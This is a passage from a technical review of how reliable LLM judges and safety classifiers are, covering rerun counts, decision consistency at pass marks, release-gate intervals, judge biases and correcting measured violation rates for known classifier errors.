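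These are projections from a model of the data, made without collecting new verdicts under each design. Messing did check the approach on MMLU, a multiple-choice test whose answer key gives the true accuracy. MMLU needs no judge, so the options were to add questions, prompts or reruns. Making every call three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that added new questions first, then extra prompts once the questions ran out.

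### How large a benchmark needs to be

Benchmark designers face the same choice when a language model does the scoring. Anand compares AI systems on the same items with the same judges, so overall severity cancels out, but a judge may still favour one system over another. With a single judge, the reliability of the comparison approaches a ceiling as the number of items grows:

$$E\rho^2 \rightarrow \frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{sj}}$$

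Here σ²_s is the variance between systems and σ²_sj is the variance from judges favouring different systems. The table shows the ceiling for three sets of questions and the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 with 30 items and three reruns.

| Question set | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed | Ceiling, all nine judges | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 5 | 0.600 | 25 |
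| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 3 | 0.706 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 1 | 0.792 | 2 |

The three additional judges were a deliberately weak model, an older model, and a second copy, served by a different route, of one of the six. Including them raised the number of judges required for MT-Bench from five to 25, so the required number depends heavily on which judges a researcher considers acceptable.

Anand calculated the best way to split a fixed budget of calls between items, judges and reruns. On MT-Bench, the best split was 30 items and four judges for 120 calls per system, and 108 items and ten judges for 1,080 calls. Running each judge once per item was best at every budget examined.

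D-study formulas assume that averaging k judges divides the judge terms by k. Anand tested this with panels of two and three judges and found that the variance was 0.93 to 1.11 times the predicted value. This is compatible with Kohli's finding that errors in panels are correlated, because Kohli measured errors against human labels. A D-study counts a mistake that all the models share as part of the universe score, so the variance can fall about as predicted while the shared mistake remains.

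Changing the scoring instructions helped more than adding judges. When Anand replaced a general 0-to-5 rubric with MT-Bench's own template, with its ten-point scale and reference answers for some questions, the number of judges needed on matched material fell from 18 to three. A clearer policy might also reduce the number of judges needed for policy classification, although the study didn't test this.

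The same components can be used to calculate the smallest difference between two systems that a benchmark can reliably detect, which is about 1.96 √(2σ²_δ), where σ²_δ is the error variance for comparing systems. With one judge on MT-Bench, the smallest detectable difference was 0.63 points on a five-point scale for 30 items and 0.54 for 80 items. All 17 published MT-Bench improvements that Anand recovered were smaller, with a median of 0.17. The threshold is somewhat pessimistic because it uses all nine judges and the general rubric, but the median improvement is less than a third of it.

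### Estimating the number of reruns from a pilot

Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, studies how many times to repeat a question when auditing which brands a language model recommends. The method is "pilot, then solve". A researcher makes about ten runs per question, estimates the variance between cells (combinations of model and question) and the residual variance between runs, and solves for the number of runs n. Setting reliability to 0.80 gives

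$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{cell}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{cell}} + \sigma^2_\varepsilon / n} = 0.80 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{4\sigma^2_\varepsilon}{\sigma^2_{\text{cell}}}$$

Żatuchin tested the predictions on three datasets from other researchers: ChatGPT's answers to a political-opinion test under five personas, 24 models' scores on several such tests, and five models' accuracy on benchmark tasks. Components estimated from the first ten runs predicted the observed reliability to within 0.05 in 37 of 39 cases, and the other two were partial successes.

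The strongest evidence comes from the first collection, which had 100 runs per question. There, using ten runs to predict the reliability of averages over 20 and 50 runs gave errors of at most 0.038. The other two collections had only ten runs each, so 29 of the 39 predictions appear to have been checked against the same runs used to estimate the components. None of the data in the three collections concerns policy verdicts.

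The number of runs needed for reliable ratings varied by model. With five runs, 22 of the 24 models reached a reliability of 0.80, but one reached only about 0.07. The first version of the study recommended fixed numbers of runs for different kinds of work, such as five to seven for exploratory work. The current version withdraws these recommendations because they were based on figures from synthetic data.

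A pilot can also fail to show how many runs are needed. For five versions of one gift question, the formula gave 56 runs, but the 95% interval started at 19 and had no finite upper limit.

The rule covers only reruns. In the invented example, the variance between items for one configuration is 0.088 and the rerun variance is 0.005, so n is 0.23 and a single run is enough. But if the operator wants the verdict to hold across wordings and models, Φ for that single run is 0.60.

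### Filters that can afford only one call

A live filter has to answer quickly because a user is waiting. Running nine calls in parallel avoids most of the delay, but the filter still has to wait for the slowest call, and the operator pays for all nine. Many filters will make only one call. For them, the D-study is mainly useful for showing how much the choice of wording and model matters, so the operator knows whether to spend time improving the policy or comparing models.

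The reported coefficient has to match the design in use. If a team reports a Φ of 0.84 from nine calls but deploys only one of the nine configurations, the applicable Φ is 0.60. Zhu recommends reporting Φ for a single wording because a deployment uses only one.

Small pilots make these predictions uncertain. Zhu simulated 200 studies of 210 responses and three wordings, with a judge that always gave a response the same score under a given wording. Φ averaged 0.865, but the middle 90% of studies ranged from 0.667 to 0.988. Two teams using the same judge but different sets of three wordings could therefore disagree about whether they need to average over wordings. The projected gain also depends on how varied the wordings are, so three near-identical paraphrases will produce little variance for averaging to remove.

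Averaging also creates a different classifier. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) combined three inexpensive models that marked 1,000 olympiad proofs as pass or fail, and compared their verdicts with human grades.

| Rule | Agreement with humans | Share of its passes that humans also passed | Share of human passes it found |
|---|---|---|---|
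| Best single model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | 87.3% | 81.5% | 81.2% |
| Majority of three | 86.3% | 74.4% | 91.2% |
| All three must pass it | 87.9% | 85.5% | 77.7% |

The three rules agree with humans about equally often but make different kinds of mistake. If three policy classifiers block a message only when all of them flag it, they block fewer innocent messages and miss more violations than they would under a majority vote. An operator therefore has to check the combined classifier against gold labels, because its error rates differ from those of its members.

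### Extra calls only where verdicts are unstable

Most items get the same verdict from every configuration, so averaging nine calls on all of them wastes money. A cheaper scheme makes two calls per item, with different models and wordings, and adds seven more only if the two disagree. In the invented example they disagree on 8% of items, so the scheme averages 2 + 0.08 × 7, or about 2.6 calls per item. It misses items on which the first two calls agree but most of the other seven would disagree with them.

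*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) presents a more formal method for numerical scores. Each new call goes to the item with the highest ratio of estimated score variance to calls already made for that item. They tested the method on 1,000 responses by drawing from 30 stored scores per response, and measured the largest error in any response's average score. Saha et al. conclude that the method needs about half as many calls as an even split. With 50,000 targeted calls, the largest error was smaller than with 100,000 evenly spread calls in four of eight comparisons and somewhat larger in the other four.

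The method needs a lot of data before it can target particular responses. In the main experiments, it spread the first 20,164 calls evenly, about 20 per response. That is too many for a live filter, but the method could suit a release test, where there is more time. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the problem to several judges with different prices, so an algorithm also chooses which judge to call.

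If a configuration flags an item about half the time, more calls to that configuration won't settle how the item should be classified. Calls to other models may help, but if their results are also split, a human reviewer is the better choice.

Several groups are studying how to pick items for review. Bachar, Levi and Ben-Porat (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, train a second model to predict when a moderation verdict is unreliable, using token probabilities and other signals in the first model's output. They report a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than with existing uncertainty measures.

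*Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) measures how much several moderation agents disagree and also compares their reasons, since two agents can reach the same verdict for different reasons or opposite verdicts for similar ones. Sorting items this way was better than measuring the amount of disagreement alone at finding content that human annotators disagreed about. The researchers have not yet tested with human reviewers whether the method improves decisions or saves time.

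## How reliable a pass-or-fail decision is

A gate depends only on whether a score falls above or below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a message that scores 0.02 on one call and 0.20 on the next gets the same result both times, while a message that scores 0.49 and then 0.51 gets different results. Coefficients such as Φ summarise variation over the whole range of scores, but an operator needs to know how often a message's score crosses the threshold between calls.

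### Decision consistency and decision accuracy

*Decision consistency* is the probability that a second measurement would give the same pass-or-fail decision. *Pass-Fail Reliability for Tests With Cut Scores* (Breyer and Lewis, 1994) estimates it for exams as the chance that two alternate forms of a test would classify a candidate the same way. *Decision accuracy* is the probability that the decision is correct, which for a policy classifier means it matches the gold label.

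Suppose a release test measures a system's violation rate with a standard error of 1 percentage point, and the system fails if the measured rate is above 5%. The earlier formula for repeated calls gives the chance that two tests agree.

| System's real violation rate | Chance that one test fails it | Chance that two tests agree |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| 4% | 16% | 73% |
| 4.5% | 31% | 57% |
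| 5.5% | 69% | 57% |
| 8% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The measurement error is the same in every row, but it rarely changes the decision for a system at 2% or 8%. At 4.5%, two tests of the same system agree only slightly more than half the time.

The consistency of pass-or-fail decisions depends on the threshold as well as the reliability of the scores. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, describe a method that treats two sets of scores as normally distributed, with a correlation equal to their reliability. If the reliability is 0.8 and the threshold is at the average score, the method predicts that 79.5% of decisions will match. If the threshold is two standard deviations above the average, it predicts that 97.4% will match, mainly because few items score that high. Only about 43% of the items that exceed this higher threshold the first time exceed it again. When violations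 are rare, decision consistency, like raw agreement, can therefore be high even if many flagged items would not be flagged again.

Exam researchers seldom have anything like a gold label for a candidate's ability. Lee and Harris explain that these researchers therefore define accuracy as agreement between the decision and the candidate's *true score*, the average over repeated tests. This is a weaker standard for a policy classifier, because the classifier's average verdict can also be wrong.

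### Estimates from one round of scoring

Giving an exam twice is expensive, so test developers have methods for estimating reliability from a single sitting. These methods need a score made up of several parts, such as the questions in an exam. A classifier that answers a separate yes-or-no question for each clause of a policy provides such parts, but a guard model that returns one verdict per message does not.

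*KR-20*, which Kuder and Richardson published in 1937, measures how consistently the parts rank the things being scored. For a checklist of K elements,

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

where p_j is the share of responses that meet element j and s² is the variance of the total scores. The sum is the variance that the totals would have if meeting one element said nothing about meeting another, and in that case KR-20 is 0. It approaches 1 when some responses meet nearly every element and others meet almost none. KR-20 treats as error any tendency for different elements to favour different responses, and it takes no account of the pass mark.

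The *dependability index* Φ(λ) does include the pass mark, λ. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, gives it as

$$\Phi(\lambda) = \frac{\sigma^2_i + (\mu - \lambda)^2}{\sigma^2_i + (\mu - \lambda)^2 + \sigma^2_\Delta}$$

Here σ²_i is the variance of the universe scores, μ is their average and σ²_Δ is the absolute error variance. For a checklist, this error includes differences in how hard the elements are as well as the differences that KR-20 counts. Φ(λ) equals the ordinary Φ when the pass mark is the average score, and it rises as the pass mark moves away from the average. In the invented example where Φ for a single verdict was 0.60, a pass mark of one half gives a Φ(λ) of 0.84 with the same verdicts.

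Φ(λ) is a ratio of squared distances from the cut-off, not a probability, although it lies between 0 and 1. Squaring gives scores far from the cut-off more weight than scores close to it. The closely related *error-tolerance ratio* divides the typical error by the typical distance from the cut-off. Brennan calculates this ratio for blood pressure readings from 40 people, with a cut-off of 120 for the upper number. The error in a single reading was 41% of the typical distance in a laboratory and 133% at home.

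Livingston and Lewis (1993), in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores*, do estimate probabilities. Their method first works out how many yes-or-no questions of equal difficulty would be as reliable as the actual score. With reliability R, this *effective test length* is

$$n = \frac{(\mu - \min)(\max - \mu) - R s^2}{s^2(1 - R)}$$

For scores from 0 to 100 with an average of 60, a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.8, n is about 49. The method then fits a distribution of true scores and calculates how often a candidate's result on n such questions would fall on the same side of the pass mark as their true score. The error comes from the choice of questions, since another selection from the same subject might have produced a different result.

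None of the three methods accounts for error from the rater when applied to one rater's scores. Lee and Harris note that most research on the reliability of classifications covers only errors from test items or forms, and they suggest using generalizability theory to include errors from raters.

### One judge and 210 constructed answers

Zhu tested all three statistics on 210 short answers for which the correct verdicts were certain. The answers respond to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten statements. Zhu assembled each answer from a random selection of its question's ten statements and often replaced an omitted statement with a different claim on the same topic. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which of the ten statements each answer contained. It returned unreadable output for 30 answers, so the results cover the other 180.

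One of the answers explains how a refrigerator works and contains five of the ten statements. The judge credited it with a sixth, about an expansion valve that the answer never mentions. With a pass mark of six, the answer would pass when it should fail, but with a pass mark of five or seven the decision would be the same. The judge made 85 errors in 1,800 verdicts (4.72%), almost always by crediting a missing statement. At a pass mark of five, 13 of the 180 decisions were wrong.

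KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the gold verdicts, so a scorer that made no mistakes would have looked no more reliable than the judge. The gold value follows from how Zhu built the answers. Each statement appeared in about 55% of them, which makes the sum of the item variances in the KR-20 formula about 2.47. The gold totals had a variance of 4.67, so the formula gives 0.52.

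The two values are close partly by coincidence. Random errors at the judge's measured rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the judge's actual errors clustered in particular answers and questions, which raised it again. The 95% interval for the difference between the two values is −0.073 to 0.074, so the data can't rule out a modest effect of judge error.

Zhu's simulation shows more clearly how much the coefficient depends on the answers. Zhu varied how widely the answers differed in completeness. At a spread of 0, every answer had a 50% chance of including each statement, and at a spread of 0.8, this chance ranged from 10% to 90% across answers. The table gives the average KR-20.

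| Spread of the answers | No judge errors | 4.72% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

At the judge's measured error rate, KR-20 can range from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on which answers are scored. A judge that errs 20% of the time on a varied set of answers also gets a higher KR-20 than a perfect judge on a more uniform set. Zhu makes the same objection to Choi and colleagues' rule that a judge needs a marginal reliability above 0.7, because marginal reliability also depends on how much the scored samples differ.

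Φ(λ) and the Livingston-Lewis estimate were also poor indicators of decision accuracy. In each pair below, the first figure is for the judge's verdicts and the second for the gold verdicts.

| Pass mark | Judge's accuracy against gold | Φ(λ) | Livingston-Lewis accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 0.961 | 0.741, 0.676 | 0.882, 0.846 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.928 | 0.600, 0.543 | 0.812, 0.781 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.900 | 0.516, 0.541 | 0.759, 0.750 |
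| 7 of 10 | 0.917 | 0.608, 0.673 | 0.750, 0.769 |

A perfect scorer has an accuracy of 1 at every pass mark, but its Φ(λ) is only 0.54 to 0.68. At pass marks of four and five, the judge has a higher Φ(λ) than the perfect scorer. The judge's leniency raised the average total by 0.46, which moved it further from those two pass marks, and Φ(λ) increases with that distance. At pass marks of six and seven, the same leniency moved the average closer to the pass mark and lowered Φ(λ).

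The Livingston-Lewis estimate gives the perfect scorer an accuracy of 0.75 to 0.85 because it treats the ten statements as a sample from a larger pool. An answer that contains five of these ten might contain only four of another ten. That difference matters to an examiner who wants to know how well a student understands refrigerators. An operator whose policy has ten fixed clauses usually wants to know only whether the classifier applied those ten correctly, so other possible clauses are irrelevant.

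Zhu recommends calculating each statistic on the gold labels as well as on the judge's verdicts. If the two values are close, as they are here, the statistic provides little information about the judge. A team that can run this check already has gold labels and can measure accuracy directly, so the check is mainly useful for interpreting a coefficient that has already been reported.

The study used one judge, one wording of the instructions and one call per answer, so it doesn't measure how much the decisions would change with another wording or model. Matching known statements in short answers is probably easier than applying a policy to real messages, so the error rate for policy classification may be higher than the study's 4.72%.

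### A release limit of 5%

For a system gate, the score is the violation rate. Suppose a team will release a system if at most 5% of its responses violate the policy, and the classifier flags 35 of 1,000 test responses, or 3.5%. The standard error from sampling responses is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.035 \times 0.965}{1000}} = 0.0058$$

or 0.58 percentage points. The upper end of the ordinary 95% interval is 3.5 + 1.96 × 0.58, or 4.6%, so the system appears to pass.

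The ordinary interval is unreliable when violations are very rare. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026), which sets a release rule for a small language model, notes that this interval has zero width when a test finds no failures. It instead uses Clopper-Pearson bounds, which come from the exact binomial distribution. After 100 responses with no violations, the one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate p at which (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, or about 3.0%. For 35 violations in 1,000 responses, the two methods nearly agree, with an upper end of 4.6% for the ordinary interval and 4.8% for Clopper-Pearson.

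Both intervals assume that the configuration is fixed. Suppose the team wants the limit to hold on average over all reasonable policy wordings and models, and a pilot shows that the measured rate varies between configurations with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. (In Zhang's study of judge prompts, the corresponding figure was 8.8 points for one system and 0.7 for another.) The upper end becomes

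$$3.5 + 1.96\sqrt{0.58^2 + 1.5^2} = 3.5 + 1.96 \times 1.61 = 6.7\%$$

The system no longer clearly passes. The table shows how other designs would change the bound if they measured the same 3.5%.

| Test responses | Configurations averaged | Upper end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 6.7% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 6.5% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 6.4% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | Just under 5.0% |
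| 10,000 | 5 | 4.9% |

As in the earlier D-study example, averaging over configurations helps, but collecting more responses barely does. These figures treat 1.5 as known. If the team had estimated it from the same three configurations it averaged, the right multiplier for that part would be 4.30 instead of 1.96, and the upper end would be above 7%.

The same numbers show how consistent the decision is. If the system's average rate is 3.5% and two teams each choose a configuration and 1,000 responses at random, each team has about an 18% chance of measuring more than 5%. They will therefore reach opposite decisions about 29% of the time. If they used the same configuration with different responses, they would disagree only about 1% of the time, assuming that configuration's rate is also 3.5%.

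Some published intervals count only the variation between reruns and leave out the sampling of test items. Messing reanalysed a leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents on computing tasks. The published intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also included the variation from the choice of tasks and of the software running the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

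### When the interval crosses the limit

A measured rate of 3.5% with an interval from about 0.3% to 6.7% doesn't show whether the system meets a 5% limit. A reasonable rule is to release the system if the whole interval is below the limit, block it if the whole interval is above, and otherwise collect more evidence or ask people to review the case. Extra evidence should reduce the largest source of error, which in this example means testing more configurations.

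A simpler gate compares the measured rate directly with the limit. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes one for a marketing assistant, tested on 59 to 133 scenarios over four weeks. A new version needed a safety pass rate of at least 95% and had to meet four other targets. A narrow miss put the release on hold for engineers to examine, and a safety pass rate below 66.5% led to immediate rejection.

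The hold zone is sensible, but it covers only results below the target. Results just above the target are equally uncertain, and they pass without review. Even if all 59 scenarios in the smallest set had been safety tests, a version could have failed two and still passed with a score of 96.6%. It would have needed to pass all 59 to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 5%.

Laboratories that check whether a product meets a specification have the same problem. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from Britain's accreditation body, explains why simple acceptance criteria can't define a valid decision rule on their own. A common solution is a *guard band*, a margin between the legal or technical limit and the value the laboratory will accept. ISO/IEC (2012), in a guide to measurement uncertainty, advises setting the acceptance limit to balance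 the risk of accepting a bad product (the consumer's risk) against the risk of rejecting a good one (the producer's risk).

In the release example, a system tested with one configuration and 1,000 responses would need a measured rate of about 1.9% or less to keep the upper end of the interval below 5%. A system with a real average rate of 3.5% meets the policy limit but would pass this test only about 16% of the time. A wide guard band suits a system that could cause severe harm, but for a minor update to a low-risk product, human review may cost less than blocking so many acceptable versions.

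*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off for a gate that compares a new version of a system with the old one. The gate estimates the probability that the new version's pass rate is more than three points lower. It blocks the release if this probability is at least 0.8 and requests human review if it is from 0.4 up to 0.8. The researchers simulated 1,000 comparisons in each of three situations and compared the gate with a simple rule that releases any version whose measured pass rate is no more than three points lower. The table shows the results with 200 test cases.

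| Real change in the pass rate | Simple rule releases | Gate releases | Gate requests review | Gate blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 29.3% | 22.2% | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| No change | 82.1% | 76.2% | 21.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 points better | 99.8% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The gate still releases more than a fifth of the versions that are five points worse. Its improvement over the simple rule depends on the threshold for review. When Zeloni and colleagues raised this threshold from 0.4 to 0.5, the gate sometimes released at least as many of the worse versions as the simple rule did. The simulation assumes that the judge makes no errors, so real decisions are probably less reliable than the table suggests.

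The same gate never treats missing evidence as grounds for releasing a system. It sends unreadable judge output to human review and marks a case with no measurements as "not evaluable". How missing evidence is handled can matter as much as the interval. In Zhu's study, accuracy at a pass mark of five falls from 0.928 to 0.795 if the 30 unreadable outputs count as wrong decisions.

A borderline result also tempts teams to try another configuration and see whether the system passes. Suppose a system's average violation rate is 6% and configurations vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A team that tries five configurations and keeps the lowest rate can expect to report about 4.3%, which is below the limit. Messing estimates that developers who submit 27 variants of a model to Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result would gain an expected 56 rating points with a single language-model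 judge and prompt. Averaging over three judges and five prompts cuts the gain to 32. A team can avoid this bias in a pass-or-fail decision by choosing the configurations and the decision rule before it sees any results, and by averaging over all the configurations it tries.

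## When consistent verdicts are wrong

A program that clears every message is perfectly consistent but catches no violations. An operator who compared classifiers by flip rate alone would prefer it to a useful one. Suppose 20 of 1,000 messages break the policy, and a classifier flags each of those 20 with probability 0.8 and never flags anything else. Two runs of the classifier disagree on about six messages, while two runs of the program never disagree. But the classifier misses about four violations per run, and the program misses all 20.

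### How reliability limits accuracy

A classical result in test theory, which goes back to Charles Spearman in 1904, is that unreliable scores can't correlate strongly with the truth. If the noise in a score is unrelated to everything else, then

$$\text{correlation with the truth} \le \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

Only the stable part of a score can correlate with anything. If that part makes up 64% of the score's variance, its standard deviation is 80% of the score's, so the score's correlation with the truth can't exceed 0.8, even if the stable part matches the truth perfectly.

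The limit also holds for yes-or-no verdicts coded as 1 and 0, if the noise is independent between runs. Reliability is then the correlation between two runs, which equals kappa if both runs flag items at the same rate. In Gwet's model, two raters are each right 98.5% of the time when 2% of items violate the policy. Their kappa is 0.56, and each rater's correlation with the truth is 0.75, exactly at the limit.

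A simpler relation uses flip rates. If an item has one correct verdict and two runs disagree about it, exactly one of them is wrong. So

$$\text{average error rate} = \frac{\text{flip rate}}{2} + \text{share of items both runs get wrong}$$

A flip rate of 10% therefore means an average error rate of at least 5%, and the same bound applies when comparing two wordings or two models. A low flip rate does not guarantee a low error rate, because the second term can still be large. For the constant program, the flip rate is zero and the second term accounts for the entire 2% error rate.

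### Consistent but biased judges

Norman and colleagues found two judges with this problem among the 16 they tested for both consistency and bias. They presented each pair of answers in both orders and measured position bias as how far the first answer's win rate was from one half.

| Judge | Test-retest reliability | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 |
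| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 |

Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of all 16 judges and also the strongest position bias. As Norman and colleagues point out, a judge that always picked the first answer would have perfect test-retest reliability. All the runs used temperature 0, which would make most judges look repeatable. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as consistent as Qwen and had the highest kappa with the human experts, so high consistency isn't a bad sign.

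Some of the measured bias may come from ties, which the test allowed. An impartial judge that declares a tie on 20% of pairs picks the first answer 40% of the time, which would count as a bias of 0.1. Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 0.057. Without ties, a bias that large would mean that swapping the order of the answers changed its choice on at least 11.4% of pairs, but the swap changed only 7.7% of its verdicts.

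Position bias requires two answers, so a policy classifier that reads one item at a time can't have it. Something the policy doesn't mention, such as topic or tone, can still consistently skew its verdicts. Topic skews Llama Guard's verdicts when it flags refusals that name a dangerous subject, as described earlier. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) looked at tone, testing whether safety evaluators favour responses that contain an apology, a citation or an offer to help with something else. Safe responses often have these features, but unsafe ones can too. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. That result also comes from comparisons between two responses, so the effect on single verdicts could be much smaller.

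Reruns can't reveal this kind of bias, and rewording the policy probably won't either. The test set needs polite violations, such as the threat "It would be a pity if something happened to your dog," and rude but harmless items, such as "Your soup was disgusting." A classifier that reacts to tone will get both wrong every time.

Good overall results can also hide a consistent weakness. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges would invent a preference between identical answers. Two models never did in 102 pairs, under either of two sets of instructions. But under the stricter instructions, one picked the better of two different answers only 59% of the time, and the other 79%. In a larger set of 485 items, another judge passed the study's overall thresholds but chose the labelled answer on only 58 of 154 items about following precise instructions.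 Ties counted as failures, so some of these judges may have been too cautious rather than mistaken.

### New policies and unusual content

A guard model may have learned its training policy so well that it applies that policy even when its input specifies a different one. In *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) tested five guard models on prompts labelled under either a familiar safety policy or a financial-services policy, and included the relevant policy in the input each time. They also tested the general-purpose model behind each guard. The table gives F1 for yes-or-no verdicts.

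| Guard model | Guard, familiar policy | Guard, financial policy | General model, familiar policy | General model, financial policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

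The paper's introduction reports a drop of more than 24 points in F1 between seen and unseen policies. For yes-or-no verdicts, the table shows drops of 2 to 19 points. Larger drops of the size reported in the introduction occurred only in a harder task, where guards had to name the category a prompt violated.

F1 also depends on the share of unsafe prompts, which differs between the two sets. Sensitivity, the share of real violations that a classifier flags, isn't directly affected by that difference, and it fell for all five guards, by 9 to 34 points. The financial prompts don't seem to have been much harder in themselves, because F1 changed by no more than four points for four of the five general models.

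The models missed violations of the least familiar rules most often. Liu and colleagues found that seven models missed, on average, 57% of violations of the rule on impartial financial services, compared with 17% for the rule on personal information, which the familiar policy also covers. Sandoval and Topcu found a similar gap within one policy. They added a clause that makes agreeing to help with a harmful request a violation, even if the response contains nothing harmful. On one dataset, the two classifiers not trained on this rule had a detection rate about 12 percentage points lower for it than for the other clauses. WildGuard, which was trained on the rule, caught 91% of its violations.

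An operator may not notice such misses in live traffic because, as Sandoval and Topcu observe, a missed violation passes as ordinary content and does not change the number of blocked items.

Training can reduce the problem. Liu and colleagues deleted categories from some training policies and rewrote the rules in others, changing the correct verdicts where necessary. A small Llama model trained this way reached an F1 of 0.83 on the financial policy, compared with 0.71 after ordinary training, and its score on the familiar policy did not fall. A Gemma model trained the same way reached only 0.80, about the same as before any guard training.

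Unfamiliar content, like unfamiliar policies, can make judges less accurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges validated on ordinary outputs lost much of their accuracy on unusual ones, although it tested them only on outputs that another judge had already flagged.

### Correcting a violation rate for known errors

If a team knows how often its classifier errs, it can correct a measured violation rate without knowing which verdicts are wrong. It needs the sensitivity and the specificity, which is the share of non-violating items that the classifier clears. Flags come from real violations and false alarms:

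$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true rate})$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, using error rates estimated from human-labelled items.

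If a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 5% of responses, the true violation rate is 0.02 / 0.87, or 2.3%. In 1,000 responses, there are about 23 violations, and the classifier flags about 21 of them along with about 29 acceptable responses. The system therefore meets a 3% release limit, even though the uncorrected rate is above it. Correcting the rate doesn't help when the classifier screens individual responses, because the correction doesn't identify which flagged responses are false alarms.

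When violations are rare, false alarms matter far more than misses. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest system that estimates daily what share of views goes to violating content. If that share is 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. Pinterest normally reports the measured rate uncorrected, but corrects it when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model and human reviewers approaches the smallest change the team wants to detect.

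### When the correction fails

The formula's denominator, Youden's J, measures how much more often the classifier flags violations than other items. J is zero for a program that always gives the same verdict, which leaves the formula undefined. If J is close to zero, small errors in the estimates produce large errors in the result. *Catching One in Five* (2026) discusses a judge that reported a failure rate of 0% on one dataset. Without human labels, nobody can tell whether there were no failures or the judge missed them. As an illustration, the paper calculates that if a judge catches only about a fifth of failures, a reported rate of 10% implies a true rate of 29% to 56%. This range is only a rough guide because the estimate of one fifth counts types of failure rather than individual failures.

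The formula can also give an impossible result. With the error rates above and an observed rate of 2%, it gives −1.1%, because false alarms alone should have produced about 3%. The cause is either chance or a wrong estimate of specificity.

Estimating specificity precisely takes many gold labels. Suppose the team measured the 5% rate on 10,000 responses but estimated the classifier's error rates from 200 violating and 200 non-violating items. The 95% interval for the true rate then runs from zero to about 5%. With 2,000 non-violating items, it narrows to between 1.3% and 3.3%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a classifier that judged whether pairs from different reviewers were similar. The classifier's specificity of 0.968 came from 91 correct verdicts out of 94, so the real false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%. The study's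 intervals account for this uncertainty.

The error rates must also apply to the items being measured. According to the same study, nobody had tested whether rates measured on pairs involving AI reviewers hold for pairs of human reviewers. Suppose two AI systems each have an observed violation rate of 5%, and a team assumes a specificity of 0.97 for both. If the specificity on the second system's responses is really 0.99, that system's true rate is 4.5%, almost twice the 2.3% the team would report.

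*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with shared judge error rates can reverse the comparison between them. Two models answered biology questions from a standard test, and one judge had a J of 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. The shared correction produced a confident estimate that the wrong model was better. In simulations with a large enough difference in J, the corrected comparison was more biased than the uncorrected one.

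Fiedler had better results with PPI++, a method that starts from human labels on a sample of each system's responses:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{human rate in sample} + \lambda\,(\text{classifier's rate in test set} - \text{classifier's rate in sample})$$

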